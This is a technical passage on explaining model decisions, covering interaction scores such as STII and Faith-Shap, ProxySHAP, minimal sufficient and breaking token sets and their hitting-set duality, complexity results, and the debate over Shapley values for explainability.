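An AND of three tokens satisfies this assumption, even though none of its single tokens or pairs has any effect alone. The assumption concerns Fourier coefficients, and the coefficients of all seven smaller sets, including the empty one, are as large as the triple's. A tree can also represent the AND, by checking the three tokens one after another and outputting 1 only if all are present. Calculating the tree's Fourier coefficients by working backward gives two of size 1/2 after the last check, four of size 1/4 after the middle one, and eight of size 1/8 after the first.

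Trees struggle with parity. Suppose a model scores a text +1 if it contains an even number of four negating words and −1 otherwise. This function has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, on the set of all four words. Knowing whether any one, two or three of them are present doesn't change the average score, so a tree that chooses the most informative split at each step has no basis for splitting on these words. Butler and colleagues tested functions built from isolated coefficients on sets of five inputs, and the trees predicted them poorly. SPEX can identify such a set directly because it doesn't build larger sets from smaller ones.

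ProxySPEX can still miss a pure conjunction if it has many tokens, because no method can learn an effect that never appears in its sample. Random versions of the input keep half the tokens on average, so all the tokens of a ten-token conjunction appear together in one version out of 1,024. A sample of 20,000 versions would contain about 20 of these. For a 15-token conjunction, it would probably contain one at most.

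### Correcting what the trees get wrong

Thies and colleagues developed ProxySHAP, which also starts with trees but can correct their errors. Interaction indices are linear, so the model's score is the trees' score plus the score for the difference between the model's and the trees' outputs. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' score exactly and estimates the score for the difference with the sampling used in *SHAP-IQ*. With all 2ⁿ outputs, the corrected scores are exact, but scores from the trees alone can still be wrong.

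The first part is quick because each leaf of a tree is a rule that applies when certain tokens are present and others are absent. A formula gives the interaction scores of such a rule directly. This avoids computing Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. The formula works for any index that weights Möbius coefficients by set size, as STII does for sets of size k.

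The correction can make estimates less accurate, since its sampling error grows with n and with the size of the sets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of calls is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples in a text of 1,000 tokens, the second condition would require far more than a million calls.

On 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX when using few model calls, and lower errors than regression when using many. Exhaustive evaluation provided exact answers only for up to 25 inputs. Most larger tests with known answers used tree-based models, which could favour a tree-based method, so the researchers also tested graph networks and artificial functions.

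ProxySHAP also samples differently, making every number of kept tokens equally likely, so nearly complete texts appear as often as half-empty ones. All ten tokens of an AND are then present in one version out of 11, compared with one in 1,024 when each token has an even chance of being kept. Thies and colleagues report that other sampling schemes gave similar accuracy in their tests, but the scheme could affect whether the method finds a large conjunction in a long prompt.

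## Minimal token sets: definitions and exact search

An analyst can look for the words in a review that guarantee the model's prediction, or for those whose removal would change it, instead of scoring every pair of words.

The value function v returns a number, so the analyst first turns it into a decision by choosing a threshold τ that the full text reaches. The decision holds for a version of the text if its score is at least τ, and fails otherwise. This gives two kinds of set:

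- A set of tokens is sufficient if the decision holds in every version that contains all of them, whatever else it contains. A minimal sufficient set has no sufficient proper subset.
- A set of tokens is breaking if ablating exactly those tokens from the full text makes the decision fail. A minimal breaking set has no breaking proper subset.

Suppose a text has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and the decision holds when a and b are both present or c and d are both present. The minimal sufficient sets are ab and cd. To break the decision, the analyst must ablate at least one token from each pair, so the minimal breaking sets are ac, ad, bc and bd. Ablating any single token leaves the decision unchanged, so an analyst who tested the tokens one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

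### Smallest by inclusion or by count

These definitions require only that a set contain no superfluous token, which makes it minimal by inclusion. A stricter definition also requires that no other qualifying set have fewer tokens, which makes it smallest by count. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats the two separately. If the decision requires either token a or both b and c, then {a} and {b, c} are both minimal by inclusion, but only {a} is smallest by count. Every set that is smallest by count is also minimal by inclusion. The difference matters mostly for the number of model calls, since finding a set that is minimal by inclusion can take few calls, while finding the smallest by count may require an exhaustive search.

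### What stands in the other places

"Sufficient" can also mean something weaker or stronger than the definition above. Take a set of three tokens in a text of ten, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| What the other seven places may hold | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| only the neutral replacement | 1 |
| the original token or the neutral replacement | 128 |
| any token in the vocabulary | about 10³³ |

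For a monotone v, the first two conditions agree, because adding original tokens never lowers the score. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose a model labels "good, not boring" as praise, along with the shortened versions "good", "good not" and "not boring", but not "good boring", "not", "boring" or the empty text. "Good" alone meets the first condition but fails the second, because adding "boring" changes the label.

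The last condition in the table comes from formal explainability, a field that uses logic to prove properties of a model's decisions. Researchers in the field call the minimal sets abductive explanations, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that they are also called "prime implicant" explanations and "sufficient reasons". Minimal breaking sets correspond to contrastive explanations, where the analyst may change the chosen tokens to anything.

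*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes a compromise in which the positions outside the set are filled with randomly drawn values, and the model's decision must stay the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

### Why each family determines the other

A set of tokens is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one token with every breaking set. If it shares none with some breaking set, ablating that breaking set breaks the decision but leaves the first set intact. Otherwise, breaking the decision requires ablating at least one token in the first set.

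The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal breaking sets, where a hitting set shares a token with every set in a family. The reverse also holds. In the four-token example, a minimal set that hits both ab and cd has one token from each, which gives ac, ad, bc and bd. A set that hits all four of these without a needs both c and d. A set that contains a must still hit bc and bd, and adding b is enough. The minimal hitting sets are cd and ab, the original two sets.

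*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for formal explanations by translating them into logic, where a similar relation was already known. The duality also holds for non-monotone v, provided "sufficient" has the meaning defined above. In "good, not boring", the minimal breaking sets are "not" and "good, boring", so the minimal sufficient sets are "good, not" and "not, boring". Under the weaker test, "good" would count as a minimal sufficient set even though it shares no token with the breaking set "not".

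So a token belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal breaking set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The two families can still differ greatly in size. If there are ten pairs instead of two, and any one pair is enough to secure the decision, there are 10 minimal sufficient sets and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal breaking sets.

### Finding one set

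The simplest search starts with the full text and ablates one token at a time, running the model after each ablation. It leaves the token out if the decision still holds and restores it otherwise. Once the search has tried every token, the remaining ones form a minimal sufficient set, provided v is monotone. This takes n model calls for n tokens.

In the four-token example, removing a first leaves cd, because the decision stays the same without a and then without b. Removing c first leaves ab. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) makes the same point about a deletion procedure from 1990: the order can change the result, but every result is minimal by inclusion. The result may not have the fewest tokens. For "a, or b and c", removing a first leaves bc, although a alone is enough.

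Finding a minimal breaking set takes the same number of calls. The analyst starts with every token ablated and restores tokens one at a time, keeping each one restored only if the decision still fails.

If the text is long and the set small, a divide-and-conquer search is much cheaper:

1. Put the tokens in any order and find the shortest opening stretch for which the decision holds. For 1,000 tokens, a binary search does this in about ten calls.
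2. Keep the last token of that stretch permanently, since every sufficient set within the stretch must contain it. Discard everything after it.
3. Find the shortest opening stretch that works together with the permanent tokens, and repeat until the permanent tokens are enough by themselves.

With the order a, b, c, d, the first stretch is ab, so b is kept permanently. The next stretch is a, and the search returns ab. Finding five tokens among 1,000 takes about 50 calls, compared with 1,000 for deletion. The advantage disappears once the set has more than roughly 100 tokens.

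### When v is not monotone

Both searches assume that adding tokens can't undo a decision. Language models often violate this assumption. For example, in "not bad", adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score.

Deletion can then return a set with a superfluous token, even by the weaker test. In the "good, not boring" example, suppose the search tries deleting "not" first. This leaves "good boring", which fails, so "not" stays. Deleting "boring" leaves "good not", which passes, so "boring" is removed. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which fails, so "good" stays. The search returns "good, not", but "good" alone would pass, because "not" was needed only while "boring" was present.

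A second pass would remove "not". Repeated passes end with a set where ablating any single token changes the decision, but ablating two or more at once might still preserve it. The analyst may have to run the model on about a million subsets to rule this out for a set of 20 tokens.

The stronger definition avoids this problem. Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, whether or not v is monotone, so deletion always ends with a minimal sufficient set after n tests. But testing whether five tokens of a 20-token text are sufficient can require running the model on 32,768 versions of the text.

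Finding a minimal set becomes hard again when replacements are drawn at random, because keeping one more original word can lower the probability that the decision stays the same. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a proof that, with such replacements, even a set minimal by inclusion is hard to find for a decision tree, which most people would consider easy to explain.

### Finding every set

The hitting-set relation gives a way to find a smallest set by count, and then all the others. With a monotone v, it works like this:

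1. Choose a smallest set that shares a token with every breaking set found so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
2. Run the model on that set alone. If the decision holds, the set is sufficient, and none with fewer tokens can be, since it would have to hit the same breaking sets.
3. If the decision fails, restore other tokens one at a time for as long as it still fails. The tokens that remain ablated form a new minimal breaking set. Return to step 1.

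For "a and b, or c and d", this search finds ab or cd after at most four breaking sets. To find more sets, the analyst excludes any candidate that contains a set already found. Choosing the smallest hitting set is a hard problem, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern optimisation software can do it in practice. An analyst with a reliable list of Möbius coefficients could run the whole search on sums of those coefficients instead of on the model.

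No method can list the sets quickly if there are too many of them. Suppose the decision holds when at least five of ten tokens are present. There are then C(10, 5) = 252 minimal sufficient sets. Breaking the decision requires ablating six tokens, which gives another 210 minimal sets. If the decision instead requires at least 10 of 20 tokens, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets alone. A complete list is also a poor explanation, because a reader learns more from the rule "any five of the ten" than from 252 separate sets.

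Where a full list exists, it can be used to grade answers exactly. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) uses one to test small language models that must explain a hidden rule's decisions. The model has up to 30 turns to try inputs and check whether a set is sufficient before it commits to an answer. One measure is exact recovery, the share of answers that appear on the list. Others record whether the answer is sufficient and how many more features it has than the smallest set on the list. In the four-token example, the answer abc would be sufficient but not on the list, and it would have one more feature than the smallest set.

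### How hard the search is for neural networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. The analyst can inspect the model, and sufficiency means that the decision survives every possible change to the other inputs:

| Problem | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
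|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows only as a power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even with a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly. So the smallest sufficient set of a neural network is harder to find than its smallest breaking set.

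With a single fixed replacement, one model call is enough to check a set. But Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest set is still NP-complete. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Keeping all n tokens already comes within a factor of n, so this rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

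These are worst-case results about networks in general, and a particular text may be easy. If two tokens are enough under a fixed replacement, an analyst can find them in a 1,000-token text by trying every pair, which takes about 500,000 model calls. For proofs that cover all replacements, the main limit is the number of separate verification problems. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces this computation by starting with a much smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and refining the smaller network where necessary.

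### Sufficient input subsets

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) apply sufficiency under one fixed replacement to text. They replace each missing word's embedding with the average embedding and look for a small set of words that reaches the threshold by itself.

At each step, the search ablates whichever remaining word lowers the score least. It continues until no words are left, even if the score falls below the threshold, because the score may rise again. Then it restores words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. For 100 words, this takes 5,050 calls. The researchers guarantee that removing any single word from the resulting set would bring the score below the threshold, but not that the set is minimal by inclusion.

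The method then ablates the whole set and searches the remaining words for another, repeating until the remaining words no longer produce the decision. For a function like "a and b, or c and d", Carter and colleagues prove that it finds both pairs if one scores higher than the other. However, the sets never share a word, so the method misses any alternative that overlaps a set it has already found. For "a and b, or a and c", it stops after one pair, since ablating that pair also removes a. For "at least 5 of 10", it finds two of the 252 minimal sets.

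They tested the method on beer reviews with an LSTM trained to predict aroma ratings. The same number of top-ranked words from other methods often failed to reach the threshold. The sets also differed between the LSTM and a convolutional network with similar performance. Some of the convolutional network's sets consisted of general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which isn't specific to aroma.

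The computation required grows with the square of the input length. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) presents a later version for images that ablates many inputs at a time, using gradients to choose them. The sets it finds are still sufficient but may be larger.

### Optimal robust explanations

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, wanted proofs that cover many replacements. Allowing every replacement would usually make the whole text the only sufficient set, so they let each omitted word's embedding vary only within a limited region around its original value. In most of their experiments, this region is the smallest box that encloses the word's k nearest neighbours. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so a sufficient set may have to be larger than it would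 be if only actual word substitutions were allowed.

The size of the region strongly affects the size of the smallest sufficient set. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient set was the whole review when another type of region was used with a radius of only 0.1. In *VeriX* (2022), which uses similarly bounded changes, the set is empty if no permitted change alters the decision.

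La Malfa and colleagues tested candidate sets with verification software and found the smallest with two exact search methods, one based on hitting sets. A model wrongly classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The researchers concluded from one result that it had relied on "not" and failed to recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation. In other reviews, every sufficient set contained a person's name, which the researchers interpret as bias.

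They also checked Anchors, a popular method that looks for words that preserve a decision with high probability under random replacements. For two fully connected networks, its word sets preserved the decision in more than 97% of random samples on average, but only 12.5% of the sets for one network and 7.5% for the other were sufficient throughout the permitted region. Anchors doesn't claim to prove sufficiency, but these results show that a set can succeed on nearly all random samples and still fail in the worst case.

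The exact searches used texts of up to 100 words and networks with at most 20,000 parameters, and some still ran past a two-hour limit. A language model with a billion parameters is 50,000 times larger than the largest of these networks.

### Minimal context length

A search can take little compute, even for large models, if it considers only a few of the possible sets. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider only unbroken runs of the most recent tokens. They define the minimal context length as the length of the shortest run from which a model correctly predicts the next token, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of its second choice.

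The researchers used three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For long documents, they started with the last 32 tokens and added 64 at a time until the prediction met the criterion. A text of 7,000 tokens needs at most about 110 model calls. In samples with up to 7,000 tokens of context, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. The researchers included only samples where the model's prediction from the full context was correct and confident, so the result doesn't cover tokens that the models predicted incorrectly or without confidence.

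Minimal context length counts every token in the span, including irrelevant ones, so it can be much larger than a minimal sufficient set. If a prediction depends on the last word and a name 3,000 tokens earlier, two tokens may be enough, but the minimal context length is about 3,000. A length of 32, the smallest the test can report, may include 30 irrelevant tokens. The search also stops at the first success without checking whether more context would reverse the result. The method's advantage is that the model always receives consecutive words from a real document.

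Their second version doesn't need a correct answer, because it compares the model's full next-token distribution given a shorter context with the one given the full context. Short contexts were still the most common under a loose standard of similarity. Under a stricter standard, the lengths were spread more evenly, so much of the earlier text affects the probabilities even when the top choice doesn't change.

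### When the remaining words make no sense

A set can pass the test and still look nonsensical. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed words that had little effect, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on to the single word "did". The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

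The researchers found this pattern in three tasks. They showed people the reduced inputs from examples that the models had answered correctly, then repeated the test after training the models to be less certain about such inputs:

| | Questions about a passage | Does one sentence follow from another? | Questions about an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words left, on average | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Words left after training | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
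| Human score, full input | 81 | 76 | 76 |
| Human score, reduced input | 32 | 28 | 41 |
| Human score, reduced input after training | 52 | 32 | 52 |

(The human scores in the middle column are for pairs where the answer is yes.) People also showed little preference for the reduced inputs over inputs with words removed at random. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence in models that never learned to be uncertain about meaningless text. These are older models, but the problem applies to any model whose training doesn't cover heavily ablated text.

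Carter and colleagues reply that an explanation which seems unreasonable may still describe the model faithfully. In their beer reviews, the sentences that people marked as evidence were often not enough for the LSTM to reach the same decision. Feng and colleagues partly agree. In another question, the model gave little weight to "Broncos", the only word that identified the team, and they call this a failure of the model, not the method. This argument supports treating the set as a fact about v, but it doesn't show that the model answered the original question because of the word "did".

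A stronger definition of sufficiency requires the answer to stay the same however the other tokens are replaced. The word "did" fails this test because "When did Astor invest?" also contains it and has a different answer. But proving this kind of sufficiency is infeasible for large models, and the resulting set tends to be the whole text. The extra training by Feng and colleagues changed the reduced question from "did" to "spend Astor money on?" with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a model to output a small sufficient set with each prediction, which exposes it to ablated inputs during training. Both methods explain the retrained model rather than the original, and neither guarantees a minimal set.

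The objection applies less to small breaking sets, because the analyst ablates only a few tokens and most of the text stays intact. But Carter and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest change that flips a decision can also find quirks of the model that are hard to interpret.

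## Why interaction scores and minimal sets can disagree

Interaction scores and minimal sets both come from the value function, and an analyst can sometimes use the scores to identify small minimal sets exactly.

Take a decision that is either 0 or 1, and is 0 for the reference input. A minimal switching set is a set of tokens that gives 1 when the text keeps nothing else, while each of its proper subsets gives 0. The minimal switching sets are exactly the smallest sets with a nonzero Möbius coefficient, where "smallest" means that no proper subset has one. The proof has two halves:

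- Suppose S is a minimal switching set. Its coefficient is an alternating sum of v over its subsets, and v(S) = 1 is the only term that isn't zero, so a(S) = 1. The coefficients of its proper subsets are sums of zeros.
- Suppose S has a nonzero coefficient and its proper subsets have none. Adding up coefficients gives v(S) = a(S), which must therefore be 1, and gives 0 for every proper subset.

The Shapley-Taylor index (STII) equals the Möbius coefficient for every set of fewer than k tokens, so it identifies each minimal switching set below that size. For the rule "a and b, or c and d", the Möbius coefficients are 1 for ab, 1 for cd and −1 for the set of all four tokens. At k = 3, STII gives 1 to ab and cd, zero to the other pairs and the single tokens, and −1/4 to each triple. The analyst can ignore the triples, since each contains a pair that is already a switching set.

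This is exact recovery, but the index contributes little to it, because the scores for sets of fewer than k tokens depend only on texts with fewer than k tokens. For 20 tokens and k = 3, there are 211 such texts, and an analyst could run the model on each and note which ones give 1.

The same argument works for breaking sets if the analyst starts from the full text. Let w(S) be 1 when ablating S changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. The minimal breaking sets are then the smallest sets with a nonzero Möbius coefficient of w. To find them with STII, the analyst has to apply it to w, because STII's scores for v are computed with most of the text missing.

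### Switching a decision on and securing it

If v is monotone, adding tokens can't undo the decision, so a minimal switching set is also a minimal sufficient set. If v isn't monotone, the two can differ. In the earlier example, a model labels "good, not boring" as praise. It also labels "good", "good not" and "not boring" as praise, but no other shortened version. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for "good", −1 for the pair "good" and "boring", 1 for the pair "not" and "boring", and zero for every other set.

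The smallest sets with nonzero coefficients are "good" and "not, boring", whereas the minimal sufficient sets are "good, not" and "not, boring". The score of "good, not" is exactly zero.

In this example, the analyst can still find the minimal sets from the scores. Because the triple has no coefficient, the scores at k = 2 reproduce v for all eight versions, so the analyst can test whether a set is sufficient by adding up the scores of the tokens and pairs in it. Ranking the scores, or looking for the smallest nonzero ones, gives the wrong sets.

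### Different decisions with the same scores

Sets of exactly k tokens are less reliable, because their scores include shares of larger effects. These are the scores at k = 2 for four decisions about three tokens, with the single-token score before the pair score:

| Decision holds when the text keeps | STII | SII | Faith-Shap | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three tokens | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2 | −1/6, 1/2 | abc |
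| at least two | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | ab, ac, bc |
| an odd number | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | abc |
| at least one | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, −1/2 | 5/6, −1/2 | a, b, c |

A decision that requires all three tokens and one that requires at least two of them have identical STII scores, but ablating any single token changes only the first.

The Shapley interaction index (SII) and Faith-Shap give these two decisions different scores. However, both give "at least two" the same scores as "an odd number", even though "an odd number" fails when one token is missing. STII gives different scores to that pair, but it gives "an odd number" the same scores as "at least one".

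The minimal sets lose information as well. "All three" and "an odd number" have the same minimal sufficient set, abc, and the same minimal breaking sets, a, b and c. The two differ only on texts with a single token, where "an odd number" gives 1 and "all three" gives 0. Those texts determine the minimal switching sets but don't affect the minimal sufficient or breaking sets.

Raising k to 3 separates all four decisions, but in longer texts different decisions can still have the same scores. If a decision depends only on how many tokens are kept, its STII scores at order k depend only on the decision's values for versions with fewer than k tokens and for the full text. So for any text longer than k tokens, a decision that requires all the tokens has the same scores as one that requires at least k of them.

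### Counting what the scores leave out

For 20 tokens and k = 2, there are 210 scores to summarise 1,048,575 values of v, one for each version of the text except the reference input. With any linear index, there are therefore at least 1,048,365 independent ways to change v without changing any score. Tsai and colleagues give the extreme example of a team of 11 people whose STII scores are all zero, as they would be for a team that never earned anything.

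Knowing that v is a 0/1 decision doesn't help much. There are 2 to the power 1,048,575 such decisions that are 0 for the reference input, but STII can produce fewer than 2 to the power 6,000 different tables of scores for them, because each pair score is a multiple of 1/116,396,280 between −2 and 2. Among decisions that depend only on the number of tokens present, 524,288 are 1 for the full text and 0 for the reference input. STII gives these only two different tables, depending on whether one token is enough to make the decision 1.

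An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that no effect involves more than k tokens. *TT-FSI* notes that Faith-Shap reproduces v exactly under that assumption. STII does too. But the assumption can fail even when every minimal set is small. In "a and b, or c and d", all the minimal sufficient and breaking sets are pairs, but the four tokens together have a coefficient of −1 because having both pairs adds nothing to having one.

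### Dilution

Because each pair in a ten-token conjunction scores only 1/45, or about 0.02, a much weaker effect between two tokens can rank higher.

Suppose a model adds 0.9 to its score when ten particular tokens are all present and 0.1 when two others, x and y, are both present. The decision holds when the score reaches 0.5, so the ten tokens form the only minimal sufficient set. At k = 2, however, each of the 45 pairs among those ten scores 0.02, while the pair xy scores 0.1, so an analyst who reports the top pair would name the only two tokens that don't affect the decision.

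Raising k makes this worse before it makes it better. The share of each set of size k is 1 divided by the number of such sets in the conjunction:

| Order k | Score of each k-token set in a ten-token conjunction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/45 |
| 3 | 1/120 |
| 5 | 1/252 |
| 8 | 1/45 |
| 9 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 1 |

At k = 10 the effect finally appears on one set. For a text of 20 tokens, that means computing 616,665 scores.

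If the scores are exact and there are no other effects, the 45 equal pair scores show which ten tokens take part, but not whether the decision needs all ten or any two. The pair scores are therefore not enough to reconstruct the conjunction.

### Redundancy

Alternatives also reduce the scores. In "a and b, or c and d", either pair is enough by itself. At k = 2, ab and cd each score 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, and the four pairs that take one token from each score −1/6. Those four pairs are the minimal breaking sets in this example, but minimal breaking sets don't always have negative scores. In "a and b, or a and c", ablating a alone breaks the decision, but a has a score of zero.

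With ten alternative pairs in a 20-token text, each pair's joint effect is 1 unless another pair is already complete. Suppose each of the other 18 tokens is present with probability q. The chance that none of the other nine pairs is complete is (1 − q²)⁹, and the integral formula for STII gives

∫ 2(1 − q)(1 − q²)⁹ dq ≈ 0.47, with q running from 0 to 1.

So a pair that can secure the decision on its own receives less than half of the total change. The ten pairs still rank above the 180 cross pairs, which get only −0.02 each, but a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would miss all ten. With 100 alternative pairs instead of ten, each pair's score falls to about 0.17.

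For the ten alternatives, SII gives each sufficient pair a score of 0.28, Faith-Shap gives 0.22 and the Banzhaf index gives 0.08. STII comes closest to 1 because it puts more weight on texts with few tokens present, where the other alternatives are usually incomplete. Because of this weighting, STII gives pairs in the ten-token conjunction lower scores than SII and Faith-Shap do, since a pair there has no effect until the other eight tokens are present.

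Redundancy can even make a sufficient pair score below zero. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "brilliant" and at least one other word, which may be the other adjective. Neither adjective is enough by itself, so "superb" and "brilliant" together form a minimal sufficient set. With no other words present, the pair's joint effect is 1. With any other word present, either adjective is enough, so the joint effect is −1.

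In a 20-word review, the empty context has a weight of 10%, so the STII score for "superb, brilliant" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This is by far the largest score in magnitude, but someone looking for sufficient sets would expect it to be positive. "Superb" with any ordinary word scores about +0.09. In a four-word review, the empty context has a weight of 50%, so "superb, brilliant" scores exactly zero and would drop out of the explanation.

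### What minimal sets leave out

A minimal set gives no indication of how large an effect is, and it can change with the threshold. Take a model that simply adds 0.5 for token a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. It has no interactions, so its STII scores at k = 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the single tokens and zero for every pair. These are its minimal sets:

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal breaking sets |
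|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | a; b; c | abc |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | a; b | ab |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | a; bc | ab; ac |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | ab; ac | a; bc |
| above 0.7, up to 0.8 | ab | a; b |
| above 0.8, up to 1 | abc | a; b; c |

Each token contributes to the model's output independently, and the fourth row contains pairs because no single token reaches the threshold. Someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that a interacts with b or with c. No row shows that a contributes more than twice as much as c.

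Interactions in a model's score don't always change the minimal sets. In "not bad at all", treated as the three units "not", "bad" and "at all", the score is 0.3 for "not bad" and 0.7 for the full phrase. With a threshold of 0.2, the minimal sufficient set is "not, bad", which doesn't show that adding "at all" raises the score by 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the set contains all three units.

Part of the disagreement between scores and sets therefore comes from comparing two different functions. The scores usually describe the model's graded output, while the sets describe a decision made from it. If the analyst applies STII to the decision in the third row, which holds for a alone or for b and c together, the scores are 1 for a, 2/3 for bc, and −1/3 each for ab and ac. The threshold introduces these interactions, which the graded output did not have.

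Using the decision for both interaction scores and minimal sets makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't remove the other problems, because "all three" and "at least two" are already 0/1 decisions.

### The dispute over irrelevant inputs

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have used minimal sufficient sets to criticise Shapley values themselves. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. They count a set as sufficient only if fixing its inputs guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The value function they examine fixes some inputs and takes the unweighted average of the model's output over all possible values of the rest.

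*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists faults in exact Shapley values. An irrelevant input can have a nonzero value, even one larger than a relevant input's, and a relevant input can have a value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva extended this to larger models by constructing yes-or-no functions whose Shapley values have these faults, for any number of inputs above two or three.

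Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with two yes-or-no inputs. If input 1 is yes, the output is 1. If input 1 is no, the output is 1.5 when input 2 is yes and −0.5 when it is no. In the case they explain, both inputs are yes. Input 1 secures the output by itself, so input 2 is irrelevant. The averages are:

| Inputs fixed to yes | Average output |
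|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| input 1 | 1 |
| input 2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing input 1 raises the average by 0.25 when input 2 is free and lowers it by 0.25 when input 2 is fixed, so its Shapley value is zero. Fixing input 2 raises the average by 0.5 when input 1 is free and has no effect when input 1 is fixed, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know which input to change to get a different output would choose the wrong one. But the 0.25 is correct as a statement about averages, because learning only that input 2 is yes raises the expected output. The Shapley value gives each input a share of the difference between the output and its average, and no axiom requires that share to be zero for an input outside every minimal set.

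The result also depends on how large a change in output matters. The 2024 paper treats outputs as equivalent if they differ by no more than a tolerance, set to 0.5 in this example. When only input 1 changes, the output goes from 1 to 1.5. The difference is exactly 0.5, so the outputs are equivalent under the paper's own definition, and input 2 is also sufficient and therefore relevant. Any smaller tolerance gives the published result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a later overview, avoids this problem by requiring equal outputs.

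That overview also describes models that have the same faults even though their inputs and outputs are continuous, including some whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. The faults therefore aren't just an artifact of outputs that jump. All of these examples are constructions, so they prove that such models exist for any number of inputs, but they don't show how often trained models behave this way.

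The overview quotes a defence of SHAP, the popular software that estimates these Shapley values. The defenders acknowledge its limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness, its use in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. The reply is fair about the citations. Successful uses would be better evidence if someone had checked the scores against an independent answer, but the quoted passage doesn't describe such checks.

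### A different value function

The group's 2024 paper argues that the problems come from the choice of value function, not from the Shapley value itself, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats that this choice is their only cause. This claim is narrower than the "refutation" of 2023 and more useful, because it suggests a repair.

We can fix this by setting v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise. This function is always monotone, so no token has a negative marginal effect. A token in a minimal sufficient set has a positive effect when it completes that set, and an irrelevant token never has an effect. The Shapley value is therefore zero exactly for the irrelevant tokens. In the two-input example, input 1 has a Shapley value of 1 and input 2 has a value of 0.

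In a milder fix, Létoffé and colleagues kept the averaging but replaced the model's output with 1 if it matched the original prediction and 0 if it didn't. They tested this on six small decision trees from their earlier work. SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none. They had chosen trees known to cause problems, and they warn that this fix can still fail, because the original criticism was about averaging the output of yes-or-no models.

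The full repair takes more computation. Computing the new scores is NP-hard even for some kinds of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. For complex models, the group's tool nuSHAP estimates the scores from random orders and tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the original input on that set has the same prediction as the original.

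That test would be weak for language, because a set of tokens could pass without its effect ever being tested. Suppose the sample is 1,000 random versions of a 20-token text, each keeping about half the tokens. A given set of ten tokens appears in full in one version out of 1,024 on average, so there is a 38% chance that no sampled version contains the whole set.

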